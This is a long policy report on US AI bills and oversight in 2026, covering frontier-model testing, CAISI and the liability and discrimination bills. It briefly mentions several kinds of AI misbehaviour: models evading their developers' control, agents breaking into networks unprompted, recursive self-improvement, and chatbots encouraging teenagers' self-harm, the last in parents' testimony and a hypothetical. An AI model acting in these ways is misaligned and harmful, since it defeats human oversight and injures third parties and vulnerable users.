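In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic representatives had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its terms. Private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their frontier models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. If an evaluator found an imminent risk of a listed kind, it would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

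Parts of Anthropic's proposal closely resemble the July FRONTIER Act. Both would let companies pay outside reviewers, and both define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's definition covers only harm caused by biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control. The FRONTIER Act adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as conduct by a model that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

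Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to have a license, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The draft would require the government to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act first and the developer would go to court later. This difference could determine what happens in the first days of an emergency, when officials may have worrying evidence but not enough to persuade a judge.

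Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Hashim also feared that passing it would forestall stronger regulation. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" that the company had advocated openly since June. The Next Web reported that Anthropic would rewrite the language overriding state laws, which the company conceded was "not precise enough".

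There is a reasonable case for involving a judge early, because officials could misuse a power to block models against a company they dislike. Anthropic has an interest in that argument after its dispute with the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act offers more modest protection through short-lived orders and written reasons, but it lets the government act on a growing danger without waiting for a court.

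### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Don Beyer (D-Virginia), Sara Jacobs (D-California) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026 and draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the news release that accompanied the outline, Jacobs argued that no industry gets to police itself. Maloy emphasized clear rules and an outside check on companies' work, and welcomed that the bill lets Utah and other states write their own safeguards. A federal floor appealed to a Republican as well as to Democrats, but the bill would need far more Republican support to pass.

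Like the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports. The main difference is that under the SAFE AI Act, the government would decide whether a model is safe. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

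Using government staff avoids having evaluators who depend on their clients for income. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission offers some precedent, since it stations inspectors at nuclear power plants. But inspectors who spend years with the same company can start to see things its way.

Requiring tests before internal use would also cover incidents like OpenAI's in July, which rules that apply only at release would miss. The power to block a release would work for open-weight models too, because nobody outside the company would have a copy yet. However, a strict standard could prevent some of these models from ever being released.

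The most unusual part of the draft would let CAISI require a company to set and obey limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources that go into developing them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". These powers address the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same work faster. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research and development.

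A limit on resources would be easier to enforce, since officials can measure computing power. But it might not restrain capabilities, because a better algorithm can raise them without more computation. Limiting the growth of capabilities addresses the danger directly, but there is no agreed unit for measuring it. In November, OpenAI's leaders proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. CAISI would have to settle such disputes before a company could know whether it was complying.

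The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a model broke into another company's network without being instructed to, that company could hold the developer responsible. The July FRONTIER Act creates no such claim. It relies on officials to enforce its duties, though it leaves general state laws on injury and negligence in place.

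Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to halt models in an emergency, but evaluators and standards would come later. Some delay is hard to avoid, since CAISI would have to hire staff, write standards and give companies time to prepare. But even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of its rules would not apply until July 2028, and developers could release several generations of models before then.

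## Which federal body would test AI models?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the main federal office that tests frontier models, but no statute establishes it or gives it power over AI companies. The Commerce Secretary can rename it, change its mission or close it without asking Congress, and developers can legally refuse to hand over a model. The three frontier bills of late 2026 would all put their regulator in the Commerce Department. Hawley and Blumenthal prefer the Energy Department, and the White House has given the National Security Agency (NSA) the lead role in its own reviews of new models.

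The bills written specifically for CAISI would make the office permanent but would not require companies to cooperate, though a statute could do both.

### From safety institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and does not regulate. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the agreements did not require anyone to publish test results and that other frontier developers had not signed.

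Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and Fortune (2025) reported that the institute faced staff cuts a month later. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI, complaining that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

The center's current mission, described on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The center also compares American models with foreign ones and looks for backdoors in adversaries' systems. It is also supposed to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. This role is in tension with testing, because a public report of a serious flaw in an American model would help a foreign regulator argue for regulating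 it.

The center's testing changed less than its name. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST (2026), developers often give the center versions of their models with weakened or missing safeguards. A model that refuses a question about pathogens may still be able to answer it, so these versions let evaluators measure what a model can do if its safeguards fail. Some tests take place in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

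The center is short of money. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, though the department may spend less. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the center's total funding for the year at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. Britain's AI Security Institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their new models listed vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by CAISI. This may be partly because CAISI can give feedback privately, but it is still a poor result for the country that produces the models.

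The center's weak legal position became obvious in 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments. The halt may not have been total, because NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June.

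Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let publication resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that the center's published work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. In August, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to justify the halt, the departures of both directors, and the removal of web pages about the testing agreements (Khanna, 2026).

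On 29 September, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI was renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most people in Congress still use the older name. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Former officials later confirmed that the center's leaders had been asked to report there informally, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). None of these changes needed a vote in Congress. Critics feared that political staff would soften or bury the center's findings, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring it more money.

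### The bills to make it permanent

Members have tried to write the center into law since 2024. Committees have approved several versions, but neither chamber has passed one.

| Bill | What it would provide | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate, 2024) | A permanent AI Safety Institute, voluntary standards, and testbeds with national laboratories | Senate Commerce approved it in July 2024 |
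| AI Advancement and Reliability Act (House, 2024) | A permanent center at NIST for evaluation research and voluntary guidelines | House Science approved it in September 2024 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate, 2026) | Much the same as in 2024, but for CAISI | Still in Senate Commerce at the end of August 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (House, 2026) | A permanent center with $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032 | House Science approved it 29–0 in June 2026 |
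| Great American AI Act (House draft, 2026) | A permanent center that licenses private auditors, with $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 | Never introduced as a whole |

Both 2024 bills lapsed when that Congress ended, as did two related bills that the Senate Commerce Committee approved on the same day as the Future of AI Innovation Act. The TEST AI Act would have directed NIST and the Energy Department to build testbeds, shared facilities for trying out AI systems and the methods for evaluating them. The VET AI Act would have directed NIST to write voluntary guidelines for outside parties who check developers' claims.

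Senators Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the new version of the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026. It would authorize CAISI to promote voluntary standards and create testbeds with the national laboratories, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026). The law would protect the center's existence more than its independence, because the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, and a future administration could still choose one who did what it wanted.

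Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, has gone furthest in the current Congress. It would rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation and double its regular funding to $20 million a year. The bill would only authorize that money, and Congress would still have to appropriate it. Roll Call (2026) reported that Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the Science Committee, wanted more. According to Transformer, some members tried to get closer to the $100 million in the Great American AI Act, but a procedural rule barred them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

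The vote was probably unanimous in large part because the bill would not make any company submit a model for testing. It would let the center keep doing roughly what it does now, with firmer legal backing. The committee took up other modest NIST bills at the same session, including one for voluntary guidelines on preparing federal data for AI training, which also passed 29–0 (House Science Committee). H.R. 9363 had not reached the House floor by mid-September.

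The Great American AI Act was more ambitious. Besides the larger budget, it would have let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal federal scale and charge fees to auditors and large developers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Higher pay would help CAISI compete with AI companies for staff. Fees would reduce its reliance on annual appropriations but make it more dependent on the industry it oversees. The FRONTIER and SAFE AI bills would go beyond all of these proposals by attaching legal duties and emergency powers to model testing.

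### Testing by executive order

Without a statute, the administration relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking abilities. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

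The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, lead this work. The Commerce Department, through NIST, has only a consulting role. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized by Gizmodo. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for review, but Trump rejected it over concerns that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

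The arrangement could miss dangerous models. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a major developer might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short. The order also concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would not be covered. The administration finalized the testing framework in early August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

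The system is also less voluntary than the order implies. On 12 June the Commerce Department's export-control bureau told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. Amazon had taken concerns about Anthropic's safety to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Developers therefore have good reason to cooperate with reviewers, but no public standard specifies what would satisfy them.

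In October Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its chair. It has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, noted. It has worked through an accord that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September. On 3 December the White House published dates for those companies' commitments:

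- By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

These pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. Still, the accord could put auditors inside the main companies well before any bill would. It would also give Congress some experience to draw on if the companies or the White House disclose what the auditors find.

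### Choosing a host

The candidates differ in what they know, how openly they work and whom they already serve.

| Body | Relevant expertise | Secrecy | Power over developers now | Threats to independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce (CAISI) | Already tests frontier models, but with a small staff | Can publish, and can also work in classified settings | CAISI has none; another Commerce bureau controls exports | The department promotes business, and the White House has intervened repeatedly |
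| Energy | Nuclear weapons laboratories and supercomputers | Long practice with classified work | None | It has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies |
| Homeland Security (CISA) | Defense of civilian networks and infrastructure | Handles both public and classified warnings | None | Has lacked a Senate-confirmed head |
| NSA | Hacking and cyber defense | Mostly classified | Decides which models the voluntary reviews cover | Sets the standard and also applies it |

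At an event that Roll Call covered in September, Trahan said she wants the Commerce Department to handle AI safety so that the work is "out in the open" and not "buried inside the national security apparatus". When tests are published, outside scientists can find mistakes in them and customers can learn which models are insecure. But a full account of how a model helped someone design a weapon could be dangerous. A testing body could publish its conclusions and classify the details. This would work better if a statute required some publication, so that officials could not stop all of it, as they did in June.

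Commerce may be the wrong department to test models because its main mission, economic growth, can conflict with delaying a profitable product. Members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI to Energy, Defense or State for this reason, Transformer reported. Energy is the strongest candidate of the three because its laboratories already combine secrecy with large-scale computing. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would put its testing program there. However, few of the people who now test frontier models for the government work at Energy, and CAISI could lose some of its staff, its main asset, in a transfer.

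The Department of Homeland Security looks like a weaker choice to test models. By June 2026 the administration had cut the staff of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. Lieu and Moran would give the department power to order shutdowns, which is a separate job from testing. It could base those orders on another agency's findings, as long as the two shared information quickly in an emergency.

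The NSA probably knows most about hacking, but it has less claim to expertise in biology or in models that evade their developers' control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the NSA's double role under the June order also means nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. The group proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centers already have secure facilities, and they do not depend on AI developers for income because their contracts restrict work for other clients. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

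H.R. 9363 would leave CAISI inside NIST for now but require a study of moving it to another Commerce Department office or making it a separate agency within the department. The study would also consider whether the center needs more money and legal authority. That question matters more than where the center is housed, because it would still need developers' permission to test their models after a move.

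## Who would be liable when an AI system causes harm?

No federal statute settles who must pay when an AI system injures someone, so injured people have to sue under state tort law, which governs compensation for injuries. The outcome is hard to predict because it is unclear whether Section 230 protects a company from claims about text generated by its own model, and whether a chatbot counts as a product. The second question matters because claims over defective products are easier to win than claims over badly performed services. Several bills would resolve one of these questions in favor of the people suing, while the RISE Act would give some developers immunity.

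### Section 230 and a model's own words

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that comes from "another information content provider". It defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information.

In most cases, immunity depends on whether "another" party provided the content. If a user posts a false accusation on a social network, the network is immune because the user wrote it. But if someone asks a chatbot about a neighbor and the model invents a criminal conviction, no other person wrote that statement. The developer built the system that composed it, so the developer appears at least partly responsible, which is enough to lose the immunity.

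Developers can argue that Section 230 protects them because the model was trained on other people's writing and the user's prompt steered the reply. This argument is strongest when a chatbot repeats a passage from someone's web page, much as a search engine does, and weaker when it composes new advice in a private conversation. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court argument in February 2023 that AI-generated text might fall outside Section 230, but the Court decided that case without ruling on the statute.

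### Product or service

A plaintiff who sues for negligence must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the plaintiff only has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, however careful the company was. Courts developed strict liability for physical goods such as cars, and they have generally refused to extend it to services or to the ideas in books. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim from two people who became seriously ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. But courts have treated aeronautical charts as products, because pilots use them much like instruments.

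Companies usually call their chatbots services, platforms or tools rather than products, according to Giella (2026) in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. The law firm Leake & Andersson calls the future of such claims uncertain in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. States could resolve the question by statute. The New Jersey bill, introduced in October 2026, would classify chatbots as consumer products and make providers liable even if they had taken all reasonable care.

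### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

Hawley and Blumenthal tried to remove the doubt about Section 230 in June 2023. According to Tech Policy Press' summary, *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act*, their bill would have lifted the immunity for any civil claim or criminal charge in which the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision" of generative AI. Plaintiffs would still have needed grounds to sue under another law.

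On 13 December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz objected, warning that the bill could hold back American AI. Hawley replied that it only let parents go to court on the "same terms as anybody else", according to his office's *Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable*. The bill lapsed a year later.

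Opposition outside Congress was unusually broad. TechFreedom's *Eliminating Section 230 for AI Puts All User Generated Content at Risk* describes a letter against the bill whose signers included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity. They feared the bill would harm free expression and content moderation as well as innovation, and its wording gave them reason to. For example, if a user had a social network's AI writing assistant correct the grammar of a defamatory post, the network might lose its immunity for the whole post because its AI was involved, even though the user supplied the accusation. A clause limited to material that the model itself originated would have avoided much of this problem.

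### What the parents told the Senate

On 16 September 2025, three parents testified before a Judiciary subcommittee that Hawley chaired. Matthew Raine's son Adam had died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which Raine said had turned from a homework helper into a "suicide coach". Megan Garcia had brought the Florida lawsuit after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died following a long attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. She testified that the company called his final messages trade secrets and would not let her see them. A Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe said her son had harmed himself. She said Character.AI had tried to force the family into arbitration under terms her son accepted at 15, which capped the company's liability at $100.

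The hearing gave senators of both parties a specific harm to address in legislation. It also showed that a right to sue may not help the family much if the company holds the evidence and its terms of service keep them out of court. Two bills followed within six weeks.

### The AI LEAD Act

Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 29 September 2025. Hawley asked in his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025) why parents could sue the maker of a defective toy car but not the maker of an AI system.

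The bill would treat every AI system as a product. It defines an AI system as software that makes or assists predictions, recommendations or decisions using almost any computational method, so it would cover a simple credit-scoring program as well as a frontier model. It does not exempt small developers. Harm includes physical injury and property damage. It also includes financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress, which ordinary product law often excludes when they occur alone.

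A developer would be liable if a plaintiff proved any one of four things, along with the resulting harm:

- Careless design. The plaintiff would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Design includes the choice of training data, testing and fine-tuning.
- Inadequate instructions or warnings. The developer must have known of the risk or been in a position to foresee it. It would not have to warn of obvious dangers, but the bill presumes that a danger is not obvious to a user under 18.
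- A broken promise. The system did not live up to a specific claim the developer made about it.
- A defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. Here liability is strict, so taking "all possible care" would be no defense.

Strict liability would help plaintiffs most, but the bill doesn't define a defective condition. A brake that fails is plainly defective, but courts would have to decide how many terrible answers make a chatbot defective, and one in ten million conversations may or may not be enough. The bill makes it somewhat easier to prove careless design by letting a court infer a defect from the kind of incident that defects ordinarily cause.

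Deployers, the businesses that use an AI system, would be liable if they substantially modified it or intentionally misused it. They could also have to pay in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. That protects victims, but a small company that had downloaded a free foreign model might not expect to be liable. The bill would require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits on their behalf, though a developer that ignored the rule might be hard to pursue.

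Individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue in federal court. The bill does not list companies among them, although its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer". A business whose network an AI agent had damaged might therefore need an attorney general to bring the case. Plaintiffs would have four years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. For children, the four years would not start until they turned 18.

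The bill also covers the kind of contract Jane Doe described. It would bar developers from using terms that waive rights, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability, and courts could not enforce such terms. The federal act would override state law only where the two conflicted, and states could keep stronger protections.

The bill would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm occurred earlier. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, warns that this raises questions of fairness and due process. The bill also has no clause on Section 230, a less noticed gap. A developer could still try to use Section 230 as a defense, although a court might be reluctant to let it defeat a later law written to make developers liable.

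### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in June 2025. It concerns AI tools that doctors, lawyers, engineers and other licensed professionals use to serve clients. A developer that met the bill's disclosure conditions would be immune from civil suits, including those under state law, over errors its tool made in that setting.

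Before release, the developer would have to publish a model card describing the system's training data, test results and limitations. It would also have to publish the model specification, the instructions that shape the system's behavior. These include the hidden prompt the model receives before a user types anything and the guidance given to people who rate its answers in training. The developer could withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each omission in writing. It would have to update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure. Immunity would not cover recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud.

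A patient could still sue the doctor. Senator Lummis argued in her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that professionals remain responsible for their advice and need to know what their tools can do. The exchange is reasonable where a professional can check the output, as a lawyer can look up a citation. It is harder to defend where the professional can't detect the error. If a diagnostic model misses a tumor that no radiologist would have seen, the radiologist can't prevent the next mistake. The developer perhaps can, but would have less financial reason to do so.

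Durbin and Lummis are both retiring from the Senate in January 2027, so each bill will need a new lead sponsor.

### The GUARD Act

Hawley introduced the GUARD Act with Blumenthal and 18 other senators on 28 October 2025. It would regulate chatbots directly instead of relying on families to sue. The Judiciary Committee approved a revised version 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026, according to Medill (2026), Northwestern University's journalism school. Bill Sponsor, a legislative tracker, lists no action after 11 May, when the bill went onto the Senate's calendar.

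The revised *GUARD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would ban anyone under 18 from using AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a continuing personal or emotional relationship. Companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until users proved they were adults, for example with a government ID, and entering a birth date would not be enough. Every consumer chatbot would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is not human.

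The bill would also make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing or recklessly disregarding that it draws minors into sexual content or "solicits, induces, or coerces" them to harm themselves or others. Each offense could bring a fine of up to $250,000. The original text, which the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) prints beside the new one, set the maximum at $100,000 but also covered chatbots that merely "encourage" suicide. It would have required age checks for all chatbots, including homework helpers.

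The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) welcomed the narrower definition of a companion but thought it could still cover a customer service chatbot that responds sympathetically to a frustrated caller. Higher fines would give companies more reason to shut out users in doubtful cases. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) opposes age verification and blanket bans, and favors parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Companies can also lobby over the definitions. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that Google has helped write state chatbot safety rules while seeking exemptions.

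The House has passed a children's safety package that several senators have called "toothless". In August 2026 a Senate committee advanced four competing proposals, some of which cover chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

### One case under each law

Suppose a 15-year-old boy talks to a companion chatbot every night for months. He tells it that he wants to hurt himself. The chatbot encourages him and never suggests that he seek help. He injures himself but survives, and his parents want to hold the developer responsible.

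Under current law, they could sue in state court for negligence and for a defective product. The developer might argue that Section 230 or the First Amendment protects the chatbot's words, that the chatbot is a service, and that the boy agreed to arbitration. It would also argue that something else caused the injury, such as depression or trouble at school. The bills would change the case in different ways:

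| Bill | What the family could do | What could still defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | Bring the same suit, with no Section 230 defense | Every other argument |
| AI LEAD Act | Sue in federal court over the design, the lack of warnings or a defect, despite the arbitration clause | Failure to prove that the chatbot caused the injury, and possibly Section 230 |
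| RISE Act | Sue as under current law, because no professional was using the chatbot | The same arguments as now |
| GUARD Act | Ask officials to act, since families could not sue under it, and still bring state claims | Officials might decline, and a criminal case would need proof of knowledge or recklessness |

If a therapist had used the chatbot to treat the boy, the RISE Act would make the developer immune as long as it had met the disclosure conditions and had not been reckless. The parents would then have to sue the therapist.

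Under the GUARD Act, the company would face a civil penalty if it had skipped the age check. The criminal charge would be harder to prove. If the chatbot had urged the boy to hurt himself, that would probably count as soliciting, but the revised wording might not cover a chatbot that only agreed his life was hopeless.

### Deepfakes and AI agents

The DEFIANCE Act, the liability bill that has advanced furthest, would let victims sue the people who create sexually explicit deepfakes of them, but would mostly not affect AI developers. The Senate passed it unanimously on 13 January 2026, during an uproar over such images on Elon Musk's platform X, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026). Damages would start at $150,000 and rise if the image led to harassment or assault, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The act would fill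 a gap in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, under which victims can't sue. But many creators are anonymous or have little money, so victims may be unable to collect a large award.

The Senate also passed an earlier version of the DEFIANCE Act, in 2024, but it stalled in the House. The current version was still at the House desk in June 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*.

Newer proposals deal with AI agents that break into computer systems. In late September 2026, Hawley announced a bill to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, is working with him on it (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so plaintiffs would have to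 meet a harder standard than under the AI LEAD Act. A week later, Trahan released a draft CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm from their agents (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act draft has a similar clause.

### Are lawsuits better than rules?

Supporters of liability argue that it can adapt to harms nobody predicted. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said at Hawley's September hearing that common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations. The GUARD Act's drafting history supports his view, since its sponsors had to rewrite their definition of a companion within months and critics still think it covers the wrong products. A court could avoid that problem by asking whether a particular chatbot was reasonably safe for a particular child. Liability also applies to developers below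 any computing threshold, and it doesn't depend on an agency having enough staff.

However, common law adapts only when courts issue decisions. Garcia's case lasted about 15 months and ended in a settlement, which may have been best for her family but left other courts with no appellate ruling to follow. A company that expects to lose an important case can usually avoid a precedent by paying to settle.

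Proof is another obstacle for plaintiffs. The developer holds the conversation logs and may have withdrawn the version of the model that caused the harm. The same prompt can produce different answers, so an expert may be unable to reproduce the failure. Hacking laws often require intent, which is hard to apply to software. Ohm raised this problem and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, but even under strict liability a plaintiff must connect the system to the injury.

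Supporters of licensing point out that the argument for liability is weakest for catastrophes, because a developer can't lose more than it is worth. If a developer worth $10 billion has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $10 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $100 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would spare others about ten times that amount in expected harm.

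Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap. Congress requires nuclear plant operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a major accident. In return, it caps their liability. Neither the AI LEAD Act nor the RISE Act requires developers to carry insurance. Insurers might also struggle to price coverage for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

Safety rules and lawsuits can also reinforce each other. Under the AI LEAD Act, a system that violated an applicable safety law would count as defective with respect to the risks that law addresses. A plaintiff could therefore rely on a standard that Congress or a regulator had already set, instead of persuading each new jury what a careful AI developer does. Compliance would help the developer's case but would not rule out liability.

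## What would bills on discrimination, training data and AI labels require?

The discrimination bills would make companies test software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and one would let people sue over unequal results. Other bills would make developers disclose their training data or label what their models produce. Neither chamber has passed any of these bills. They cover ordinary uses of AI, so most would apply to far more companies than the frontier bills would.

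### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

A bill from Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York, both Democrats, would require large companies to study the effects of their decision-making software and report to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The bill dates from 2019, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy group that supports it. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* shows no action on the latest Senate version since it went to the Commerce Committee in June 2025. The House version followed that September with 31 sponsors, all Democrats, according to LegiScan.

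The bill concerns "critical decisions", meaning those that significantly affect a person's access to important services and opportunities, or their cost. The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) lists education, employment, utilities, family planning, financial services, health care, housing and legal services, and the FTC could add others. A company that uses software for these decisions would have duties if it met any one of three tests:

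- It averaged more than $50 million in annual receipts over three years.
- It was worth more than $250 million.
- It used identifying information about more than a million people, households or devices to develop or run such systems.

Suppliers of decision software to those companies would also have duties, with dollar thresholds a tenth as high. The 2025 House bill keeps the $50 million and $250 million figures, according to Congress Docket's *To direct the Federal Trade Commission to require impact assessments*. Even a spreadsheet formula that scores loan applicants would probably count as decision software, because the Senate definition includes any computation that serves as a basis for a decision.

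Under the U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), a company's impact assessment would have to:

- describe the process that the software replaces, including its known faults
- compare the software's performance in tests with its performance in use
- check for differences by race, sex, age, disability and other traits, where the company has the information
- record where the data came from and whether people consented to its use
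- examine whether people get notice, can opt out and can appeal
- identify likely serious harms, and explain any that the company leaves in place.

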